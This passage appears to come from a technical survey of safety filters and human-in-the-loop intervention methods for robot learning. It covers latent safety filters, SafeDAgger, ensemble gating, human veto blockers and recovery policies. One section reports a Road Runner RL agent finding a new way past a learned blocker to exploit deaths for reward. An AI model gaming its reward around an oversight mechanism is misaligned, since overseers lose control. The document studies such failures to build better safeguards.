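| Critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
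| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

A small change in the critic's threshold nearly stopped the robot from working. The latent filter did better, but had only four fewer topplings than the more permissive critic. It also requires tuning, because its threshold should be 0 in theory but the researchers used 0.4, the only setting they report for this task.

A safety filter that works from images loses little accuracy when the data are good. The researchers tested one on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a task for which they could calculate whether the car could stay safe from a given starting point. From 250 starting points where it could, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for a filter that knew the exact position.

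### The Skittles experiments

For the physical test, a Franka arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful grasps, and 150 in which the operator picked up the bag and spilled sweets on the table. The researchers labelled the failures by hand.

To get a policy that would spill reliably, they trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 rollouts, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The filter did not interfere with a second policy, trained on good grasps, which spilled one Skittle in total both with and without it. The filter also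 worked with a human operator, blocking a sharp upward pull and slowing a sideways swing.

Changing the colour of the bags or using a black tablecloth did not affect the filter's performance, but the filter failed to prevent spills with two varieties of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the dynamics model could not predict that they would move differently.

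Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Their method also needs a new value function for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a new value function by letting the user show the filter a picture of what to avoid. The margin then measures how much the current latent state differs from the picture, and during training any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one. The engineers could protect a wine glass by supplying a picture of it lying on its side, provided the world model can predict such a fall.

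### Where failure examples come from

The spills were staged, and so were the failures in two later studies. For a Jenga task, Seo and colleagues recorded 90 failures among 720 trajectories. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) used 150 failed and 350 successful attempts to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Staging takes an operator's time, a reset after every failure and often hours of labelling. It is practical here because sweets, wooden blocks and a tomato are cheap. For the mug arm, 150 staged failures would mean 150 broken vases. A plastic vase is the obvious substitute, but the M&M's are a reason for caution. If the plastic vase is lighter and slides where a glass one would tip, the dynamics model will learn to predict the wrong motion for glass.

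Seo and colleagues used a simulated car to test how many failures the training data needs. They combined 1,000 expert trajectories, which never entered a state where a collision was unavoidable, with different numbers of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary latent filter scored 0.50 without random trajectories, 0.79 with ten and 0.97 with 500, when failed states made up 6.7% of the data. The improvement wasn't steady, since the score fell from 0.84 with 50 random trajectories to 0.75 with 100. A car with three state variables is much simpler than an arm beside a vase, so 500 is more likely a minimum than a target.

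Failures take very little effort to collect in simulation once the scene is built. Cao and Bansal scripted 3,000 attempts to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, and 1,286 of them failed. Adding random noise to a policy's actions also produces failures, and these may resemble the policy's own mistakes more closely than failures an operator causes on purpose. Most of the work is in building the scene and checking that simulated objects fall and slide like real ones.

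In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a photorealistic digital twin of the robot's scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software can redraw from any viewpoint. They ran a trained policy in the twin, shifting objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30° and adding noise. This gave about 500 rollouts per task, around 40% of them failures, without risk to the robot.

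Their safety model combines three scores: whether the camera can see the target object, whether the view resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp. A small network changes the weights during the task, because the gripper inevitably hides the object at the moment of grasping. If $h$ is the combined score and $\pi$ the policy, the recursion is

$$Q(s,a) = \min\big(h(s,a),\ \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\big)$$

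This keeps the lowest future score, as reachability does, but assumes that the policy chooses the next action. When $Q$ is negative, the filter shifts the proposed action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, repeating this until the score is no longer negative, up to ten times. To give the filter a slope to follow, Ahmed and Begum shaped $Q$ to peak at the demonstrated actions and fall away around them. A comparison model without this shaping detected danger almost as well, but its score was nearly flat in 97% of the unsafe region, so the filter had no direction in which to move the action.

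With the filter, the success rate on a real robot arm rose from 20–25% to 100% on two tasks (50 runs per condition). These figures should be interpreted with some caution.

A 25% success rate is impossible in 50 runs because it would require 12.5 successes. The tests moved objects over the same range as the training. The twin predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum call success from inside the safe region guaranteed in their conference abstract, but claim only empirical assurance in the full text.

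A bigger problem for the mug arm is that none of the three scores concerns the vase, so the arm could keep the mug in view, grasp it well and still knock the vase off the shelf. The method allows the engineers to add a score for clearance, but the twin reproduces only the look of the scene and the movement of the arm, not contact or friction, so it can't show whether a nudged vase would fall. Engineers may also need real data in addition to the twin. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained an obstacle-avoidance filter for a humanoid in a splatted scene, then finetuned it on recordings from the physical robot.

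The least demanding approach uses no failure data. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) starts from the demonstrations, samples nearby robot poses and uses Gaussian splatting to render what the camera would see from each. A pose belongs to the safe region if the goal is visible and the view is familiar, as measured by the policy's own image encoder. Near the edge of the region, a recovery controller makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the robot inside. (The paper's inequality for this step is reversed, so at the edge it rules out movements back into the region.) On a real arm sorting sweets, the method raised two policies' success rates from 50–70% to 82–87%.

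Ahmed and colleagues call this an execution guarantee, but it covers task success and assumes a path free of obstacles. A vase in the direct path violates that assumption. Demonstrations can show where a policy is likely to be competent, but they give little information about what it might break.

### When the world model imagines the wrong outcome

Gaps in the data can make a world model too pessimistic. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the simulated car's training data, the filter classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car. This error is a nuisance, but classifying an unrecoverable state as safe is dangerous.

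Seo and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training data contain no examples of it entering one of them. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into that region, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place outside. None of these images show a failure, so the value function rates the action as safe. A better failure classifier wouldn't help, because it would be right to classify the predicted images as safe.

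Their repair is to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several small networks, five in the manipulation tasks, learn to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree elsewhere. If $u$ is their disagreement about the latest step, the new margin is

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Once $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative even if the imagined scene looks fine. Reachability then steers the robot away from states that lead there.

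The researchers set $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing thresholds from held-out examples. For Jenga, they set aside 30 trajectories and found, for each, the level that 90% of its disagreement values stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these levels as $\epsilon$. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of staying below $\epsilon$ on at least 90% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

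In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only, unfamiliar counts as unsafe | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Trained on both, unfamiliar counts as unsafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

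The penalty cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but most of the failures it prevented became unfinished attempts rather than successes. It also overrode the policy on 38% of steps instead of 7%. The method in the third row, which needs no failure data, came close on success but still failed in 28% of attempts.

The result was more striking in physical Jenga, where Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings that had ended with a collapsed tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the uncertainty penalty. Since every recording was a failure, the test doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt good play. It also used only one block arrangement. Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot stop and ask for human help when even the fallback action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

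### Checking predictions against the camera

Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Cao and Bansal demonstrated this with a simulated car that crossed a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed. ACoFi, an earlier adaptive filter, also failed. It checks whether the critic's successive estimates are consistent, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong model.

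Cao and Bansal use a more direct signal, the filter's own prediction error. After each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. For the next action, it considers every latent state within a radius $q$ of its prediction and uses the lowest value among them. If recent predictions were poor, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

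Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It aims for a chosen miss rate $\alpha$, the share of steps on which the error turns out larger than the radius, and updates a running level after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. The radius is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Four hits offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate is 20%.

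The long run can be long. Without the maximum radius, the miss rate over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

For 100 steps, or about seven seconds at 15 actions per second, that is 0.17, so the guarantee allows misses on 37% of steps. The maximum radius loosens the guarantee further. A miss is an underestimated prediction error, so the bound doesn't directly limit accidents such as broken vases.

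The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On the tomato task, Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of failed throws. When the filters received images ten frames old, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many as the best alternative. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but well within the 67 milliseconds available.

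In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, the uncertainty penalty had fewer failures than the filter, but it often left the arm stalled, and the filter completed more attempts safely. The filter widens its radius only after it observes a prediction error, which is too late if the first event the world model mispredicts is the collision itself.

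### Filters that refuse too much

The encoder can also cause stalling. If it gives nearly the same latent state to a scene with a vase in the way and a scene without one, a filter that reads only that latent state must either allow the movement in both scenes or refuse it in both.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much safe and unsafe steps overlap. They group recorded steps, each labelled safe or unsafe, into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 300 of 1,000 safe steps are in such mixed cells, the overlap is 30%. To reject every recorded unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least those 300 safe steps. A filter that reads the exact latent state can refuse fewer, and finer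 cells give a lower overlap, so the number is mainly useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size.

The researchers tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the camera images but couldn't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. They used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

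| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact. The filter with the separate encoder cut that to about 7%, and the planner still reached 72% of its goals. Lost information doesn't explain the whole difference, because the same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it received the exact position of everything. The separate encoder also seems to encode the information in a form that is easier to learn from. The study covers one maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on a physical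 robot.

The 2% limit applies to all unsafe actions together, and most of those involved the walls, so it hid a serious weakness in the filter on the ordinary world model. That filter accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate encoder. To test whether an encoder had kept any information about the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model told none of the pairs apart, while the filter with the separate encoder told 86% apart. The engineers can run the same check before the first rollout, using pairs of photographs in which only the vase has moved.

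## Deciding when a human or a machine takes control

With a safety model in place, the engineers can begin the 1,000 rollouts. At every step, a rule, often called a gate, determines whether the policy keeps control or something else takes over. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers replaced DAgger's random choice with a learned model, disagreement among several networks, or a person's judgement. Newer systems still use these kinds of gates, but they learn more from each takeover.

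### The human decides

In HG-DAgger (2018), short for human-gated DAgger, a person watches the policy drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe and hands control back afterwards. The person's actions during the takeover become new training data. Because the person is steering while providing these labels, they get the feedback that the forest-drone pilots lacked.

With this gate, the mug arm's operator can react to a wine glass that no rule covers. But someone has to watch all 1,000 rollouts, and the vase's safety depends on how quickly that person reacts.

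### SafeDAgger: a learned model decides

Zhang and Cho gave the decision to a second network, which they call the safety policy. It predicts, without asking the expert, whether the driving policy's action is close to what the expert would do. The correct answer for an observation $o$ is

$$\pi^*_{\text{safe}}(o) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lVert \pi(o)-\pi^*(o)\rVert^2 \le \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

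where $\pi$ is the driving policy, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\tau$ a fixed threshold. Line by line, the algorithm works like this:

1. The expert drives and produces a dataset $D_0$.
2. The expert drives again and produces a second dataset, $D_{\text{safe}}$, for the safety policy.
3. The first driving policy learns to imitate the expert on $D_0$.
4. The software compares this policy with the expert on both datasets and marks each example 1 or 0. The safety policy learns to predict these marks.
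5. Lines 6 to 10 repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
6. The car drives. At each step the driving policy has control if the safety policy outputs 1, and the expert has control if it outputs 0.
7. The software throws away every state in which the output was 1.
8. It adds the remaining states, with the expert's actions, to the training data.
9. The driving policy trains on the enlarged dataset.
10. The safety policy trains again, because the new driving policy makes different mistakes from the old one.

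Lines 6 and 7 use the same prediction, so the only states the expert has to label are those in which the expert was already driving, whereas DAgger needs a label for every state.

Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. They set $\tau$ to 0.0025, which allows a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. By that standard, about 78% of the initial training examples were safe. On three new tracks, the first driving policy did poorly alone but drove perfectly when the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. After three rounds, which added 70,000 examples, the driving policy no longer needed help. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of examples, which the researchers picked at random from up to 390,000 per round.

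The safety policy may succeed where the driving policy fails because its task is easier. It can learn that an empty road is safer than a crowded one without learning how to steer through traffic. In the frames that Zhang and Cho inspected, it seemed to react mainly to other cars and sharp bends.

But SafeDAgger measures disagreement with the expert rather than harm. The experiment compared steering but not braking, so a car that failed to brake behind a stationary vehicle would count as safe as long as it steered like the expert. Like the squared-error loss, the comparison also treats a deviation beside the vase the same as one in open air.

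### EnsembleDAgger: disagreement between networks decides

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, criticised the single threshold for the same reason. It is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. They train several networks on the same data and let the policy act only if

$$\lVert \bar a - a^*\rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average of the networks' actions, $a^*$ is the expert's action, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between the networks, and $\chi$ is a second threshold. Menda and colleagues call the variance "doubt" and use it, like the Jenga filter, as a sign of unfamiliar states. They argue that such states are more likely to be dangerous because experts avoid danger.

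When the two conditions were compared on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks, the limit on disagreement with the expert gave the policy control in scattered states where the policy and expert agreed by chance. The limit on doubt kept the policy near states from the training data.

The argument from familiarity doesn't fit the mug arm well. The teleoperator had to go around the vase, so the demonstrations contain many states a few centimetres from the glass. The networks' doubt would be low there, even though an error could break the vase. The rule also requires the expert's action before the robot moves, at least whenever doubt is low. A person can't supply an action ten times a second, though a program easily can.

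ThriftyDAgger (2021) extended the idea by combining novelty with an estimate of risk. A safety critic or a latent safety filter can also serve as the gate, and both are designed to predict harm. However, they need examples of failure, and recording when a person says no is one way to get similar data.

### Learning from a supervisor's vetoes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a network to imitate a human overseer's vetoes. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn a slowed-down Atari game by reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The network, called the blocker, then learned from these decisions and took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

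Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers picked events to forbid. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment, so they did not have to be good at the game.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even worked on an agent that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A penalty without a blocker was much less effective, and agents trained that way never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because agents that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone no longer experienced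 the penalty and forgot it. The probability of a catastrophic action then sometimes climbed back to 0.3.

The blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where points are easy to get. The blocker stopped the agent from doing this the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. The blocker presumably failed because that position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without oversight was 0.005.

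For robots, the cost in human time is an even bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. That was cheap because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes all the time. For an agent that had already learned to avoid them, $\rho$ would be about 100,000 and the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

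A robot policy trained on demonstrations is closer to the case that takes many hours of human supervision. Suppose the mug arm needs one veto in a hundred rollouts, each veto yields one example, and a rollout lasts ten seconds. Collecting 120 examples would then take 12,000 rollouts, twelve times as many as planned, and 33 hours of watching, not counting resets.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to make better use of the human's time. During supervision, their agent planned its actions with a learned model of the environment, which gave the blocker a better mix of examples. In two small grid worlds, the agent then reached 7 and 22 catastrophic states, compared with 54 and 157 for an ordinary agent with a blocker. Some of that gain came from the planning, since the planning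 agent also did better than the ordinary one when neither had a blocker. In the second world, the agent reached those 22 states even though the blocker had caught every dangerous action in a held-out test, so a perfect test score is weak evidence that a blocker will work if the agent later reaches situations the test didn't cover.

### Copying the correction

The blocker learns only when to block an action. If the operator also steers, an intervention contains more information. Suppose the arm carrying the mug is heading for the vase, and the operator takes control 3 cm from the glass, lifts the mug and goes around. The policy can learn to copy the operator's movement. It can also treat the takeover as a preference for the operator's behaviour over its own, or the correction as a constraint on how far its actions may stray.

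HG-DAgger copies, and the results are mixed. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, used it as a baseline for finetuning the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on eight real tasks. These are some of the results, as successes out of 30:

| Task | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a flower into a bottle | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| Pick up a cube | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Hang the first light bulb | 23 | 18 | 30 |
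| Pocket a pool ball | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 20.5 | 22.1 | 30 |

EXPO-FT also lets an operator correct the robot, but it learns from more than imitation. The VLA proposes eight short action sequences, and a small network makes a limited edit to each. A critic, trained by reinforcement learning to predict task success, picks the best of the sixteen original and edited sequences. If the operator overrides part of a sequence, the corrected version goes into the training data along with everything else. The critic can therefore learn from the robot's own failures, which HG-DAgger doesn't use.

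The robots needed an average of 19.1 minutes of online data per task. On the two tasks where Dong and colleagues removed the human interventions, the system still reached 30 out of 30 but took substantially more steps, so the interventions mostly reduced the number of steps. Fewer steps mean fewer chances to break something, but the study measured task success, not damage. Thirty trials also can't rule out rare accidents. An arm that broke the vase in one rollout out of a hundred would have a 74% chance of completing 30 without breaking it.

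Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that training a robot policy to copy the operator's corrections with DAgger reduced its success rate at plugging in a phone charger from 90% to 63.3%.

People don't correct robots consistently. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, compared 20 human demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. The operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their actions varied in the states that required precision. A policy that copies all of these actions also learns the operators' uncertainty.

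The timing of a takeover also affects what the policy learns. If the operator always takes over when the robot arm is 3 cm from the glass, the corrections show how to escape from that position but little about how to avoid reaching it. Reaction time causes a different problem when training treats a takeover as a sign that the robot's latest action was bad. At ten actions a second, an operator who needs half a second to react takes over five actions after the mistake. If the arm has started to turn away by then, the penalty falls on the turn.

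### Corrections as a constraint

SiLRI, the method from the knot study, varies how closely the policy must imitate people depending on the state. The policy has to stay close to human actions in states where people act consistently, but has more freedom to follow its critic where they don't. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, an established system that trains a robot by reinforcement learning while an operator corrects it.

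BEE makes the same distinction within a single action. A person might always correct the height of the gripper in the same way but turn the wrist differently each time. BEE leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its proposals. A second network, the correction model, predicts the operator's version of each proposed action, $\hat a$, and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of its $D$ components. The adjusted action $a$ should then satisfy

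$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed limit. In the charging task, the most variable joint had about three times the spread of the most consistent one. The same deviation therefore counts about nine times as much in the consistent joint.

After around 20 episodes of corrections and at most 70 more episodes online, BEE raised the success rate from 90% to 100% for charging, from 0% to 85% for hanging up a bag of snacks, and from 37% to 90% for aligning a cloth, though the operator controlled 65% of the training steps in the cloth task. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

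Neither method's constraint is a safety constraint in the sense of the vase rule. Training penalises violations but doesn't exclude them, and in BEE the violation rate settled well above zero. Each constraint also tightens wherever operators act consistently, even if they act wrongly, so an operator who brushes the vase every time would produce a tight constraint around brushing it. If operators instead pass the glass at anything from 2 to 8 cm, the constraint loosens there, and the policy follows a critic trained only on task completion.

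### What weak interventions leave open

An operator who only presses a stop button gives the policy no correction to copy, but the policy can still learn to avoid being stopped. RLIF, a 2024 method, trains it to do this by penalising interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how much a policy can learn from this signal.

They describe a policy by $d(s,a)$, the share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting less. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the operator intervenes, the policy's intervention rate is

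$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible values of $d$ form a polytope, a solid with flat sides in many dimensions. Because $I$ is linear, the policies with the fewest interventions make up one face. If the operator stops every departure from a single best policy, that face is a single point, and avoiding interventions solves the task. If the operator reacts to only one dangerous action, the face is large and contains many useless policies, such as never moving the arm, which causes no interventions.

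Pronovost and colleagues prove that whichever policy a method picks from such a face, another policy on the face is better for some task. In a simulated moon landing, the overseer intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground.

Their remedy, RIFT, keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to the one it started from, $\pi_0$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)$$

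where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities and $\omega$ sets its weight. Suppose the original mug policy heads straight for the vase 50% of the time, goes around it 45% of the time and freezes 5% of the time, and the operator always stops the first option. Avoiding interventions gives no reason to prefer the detour to freezing, so RLIF would end up near an even split. With a very small $\omega$, RIFT keeps the original proportions, 90% detour and 10% freezing.

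The exact solution never has a higher intervention rate than the original policy, and it has a lower one unless that policy was already at the minimum. This guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the operator fails to notice. RIFT also depends on a useful starting policy. When it started from one that had learned only from interventions, its success rate stayed near 50%. In simulation, RIFT handled delayed interventions while RLIF's performance declined, but the overseers were programs rather than people.

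### A learned agent that shares out control

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automate both the gate and most of the help. A scheduler chooses between three controllers:

- the policy that is learning the task
- a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path
- a programmed plan that uses estimated object positions, for example to reopen the gripper and try a grasp again

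The scheduler learns from task reward minus penalties for using help and for time taken. If help is reliable, the scheduler could use it so often that the policy rarely gets to act, so the system regularly makes the policy run unassisted for a while. It lengthens these periods after the policy repeatedly succeeds and shortens them after safety problems. A person can still override everything.

Averaged over five real tasks, the results were:

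| Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL and UniIntervene are earlier attempts to automate interventions. Despite the low figure for UniIntervene++, humans and automatic helpers together controlled 56.04% of the training steps. Much of the human work also moved into writing the programmed plan. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed that plan. On one of these tasks, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as the policy improved.

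The scheduler's objective has no separate term for harm, so it learns which controller finishes the task. The unassisted periods also share a problem with DAgger, because measuring a policy's performance requires letting it control the robot before it is fully trained. The engineers would want a safety filter running on the mug arm during those periods.

### Reaction time, fatigue and several robots

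A person needs more time to take over than the expert program in SafeDAgger's simulator, which could take the wheel within a thirtieth of a second. Zhang and Cho therefore also trained a safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead, and report a similar trend. An arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 25 cm in that second. A gate that hands control to a person should therefore first slow or stop the arm, if stopping is safe.

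Fatigue is harder to quantify. Zhang and Cho warn that constant labelling easily exhausts a human operator, though their own expert was a program. The label mistakes in Road Runner show how much harm a few lapses can do, whatever caused them. Better policies may make the job harder in one respect, because the operator waits longer between dangerous events. If one rollout in a hundred is dangerous, the mug operator watches for almost 17 minutes between events and then has half a second to react.

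The share of steps under human control also understates the human's work. On the ring task, UniIntervene++ trained for 131 minutes, and a human controlled the robot for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But the override is only a safeguard if someone is ready to use it the whole time.

Whether one person can watch several robots depends partly on how often the robots need help at the same time. Suppose there are four robots, and each needs a human for a share $p$ of the time, independently of the others. When one needs help, the chance that at least one of the other three does too is $1-(1-p)^3$. That is about 2% at the average rate for UniIntervene++, 32% at BEE's 12.2% on the charging task, and 90% at the average rate for HIL-SERL.

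Even the 2% figure holds only if the supervisor notices every problem immediately. A supervisor who checks four robots in turn, for one second each, leaves each robot unwatched for three seconds, during which an arm moving at only 50 mm/s travels 15 cm. The robots would therefore have to alert the supervisor themselves. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the software could block any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and let a person judge it later. This works only if the software never misses a new kind of danger and the robot can safely wait. Waiting is usually safe for an arm holding a mug in open air, but not once the arm has nudged the vase.

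## Letting the robot explore behind a safety critic and a recovery policy

A supervisor who needs half a second to react can't always save the vase, so engineers can have the gate switch control to a second policy instead of a person. This matters most when the robot improves by reinforcement learning, because it must try actions that nobody demonstrated, and some of them will hit the vase while others will be good shortcuts to the shelf.

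### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one policy only to maximize task reward and a separate recovery policy only to lower the score of a safety critic. Many earlier methods trained a single policy on both goals and needed a carefully tuned penalty weight to balance them.

1. Engineers collect data that contain violations, and train the critic and the recovery policy on them. These data don't need to show the task.
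2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If the critic's score is at or below a threshold, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes the recovery policy's action.
4. The software stores the step twice, with the proposed action for training the task policy and with the executed action for training the other two networks.
5. All three networks train on the new data, and the loop continues.

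For most tasks, the researchers produced violations by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of pulling one block out of a group, they used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good results. Skipping this early training hurt results much more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterwards.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times the next best method's in simulation, and about 3 times the next best method's on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The ratio doesn't measure total damage, because 100 successes with 10 violations score about the same as 10 successes with 1 violation.

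In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the gate could call a person instead, and Lin and colleagues also conclude that people remain important for rare failures that a learned recovery policy can't resolve. *SEVI* (2026) describes making escape easier to learn by having an operator demonstrate it from positions close to failure. The recovery policy needs fewer demonstrations because it never has to finish the task.

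In some work, such as *Recova* (2026), the recovery policy repairs the scene after a failure so that the task policy can carry on. On real robots, DAgger finetuning raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Such a policy would help if the mug tipped over on the shelf, but not if the vase broke.

### FARL

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, adapted the idea to policies that have already learned from demonstrations. Their method, FARL, uses three kinds of recording:

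- Task demonstrations show the robot doing the task. The task policy first imitates them, then improves by reinforcement learning on the same recordings.
- Recovery demonstrations show how to avoid or leave a state close to failure. The recovery policy trains on them in the same way.
- Failure demonstrations show the actions that lead to a failure. Together with the task demonstrations, they train a world model.

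Before each action, the world model imagines what would happen over the next $H$ steps if the task policy stayed in control. For each imagined step $i$ it predicts a violation score $\hat c_i$, near 1 for a violation and near 0 otherwise. The risk at step $t$ is

$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\hat c_i$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount. If $C_H$ is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts. Suppose the scores for the mug arm's next three steps are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. The risk is $0 + 0.09 + 0.486 = 0.576$, so with a threshold of 0.3 the arm would retreat.

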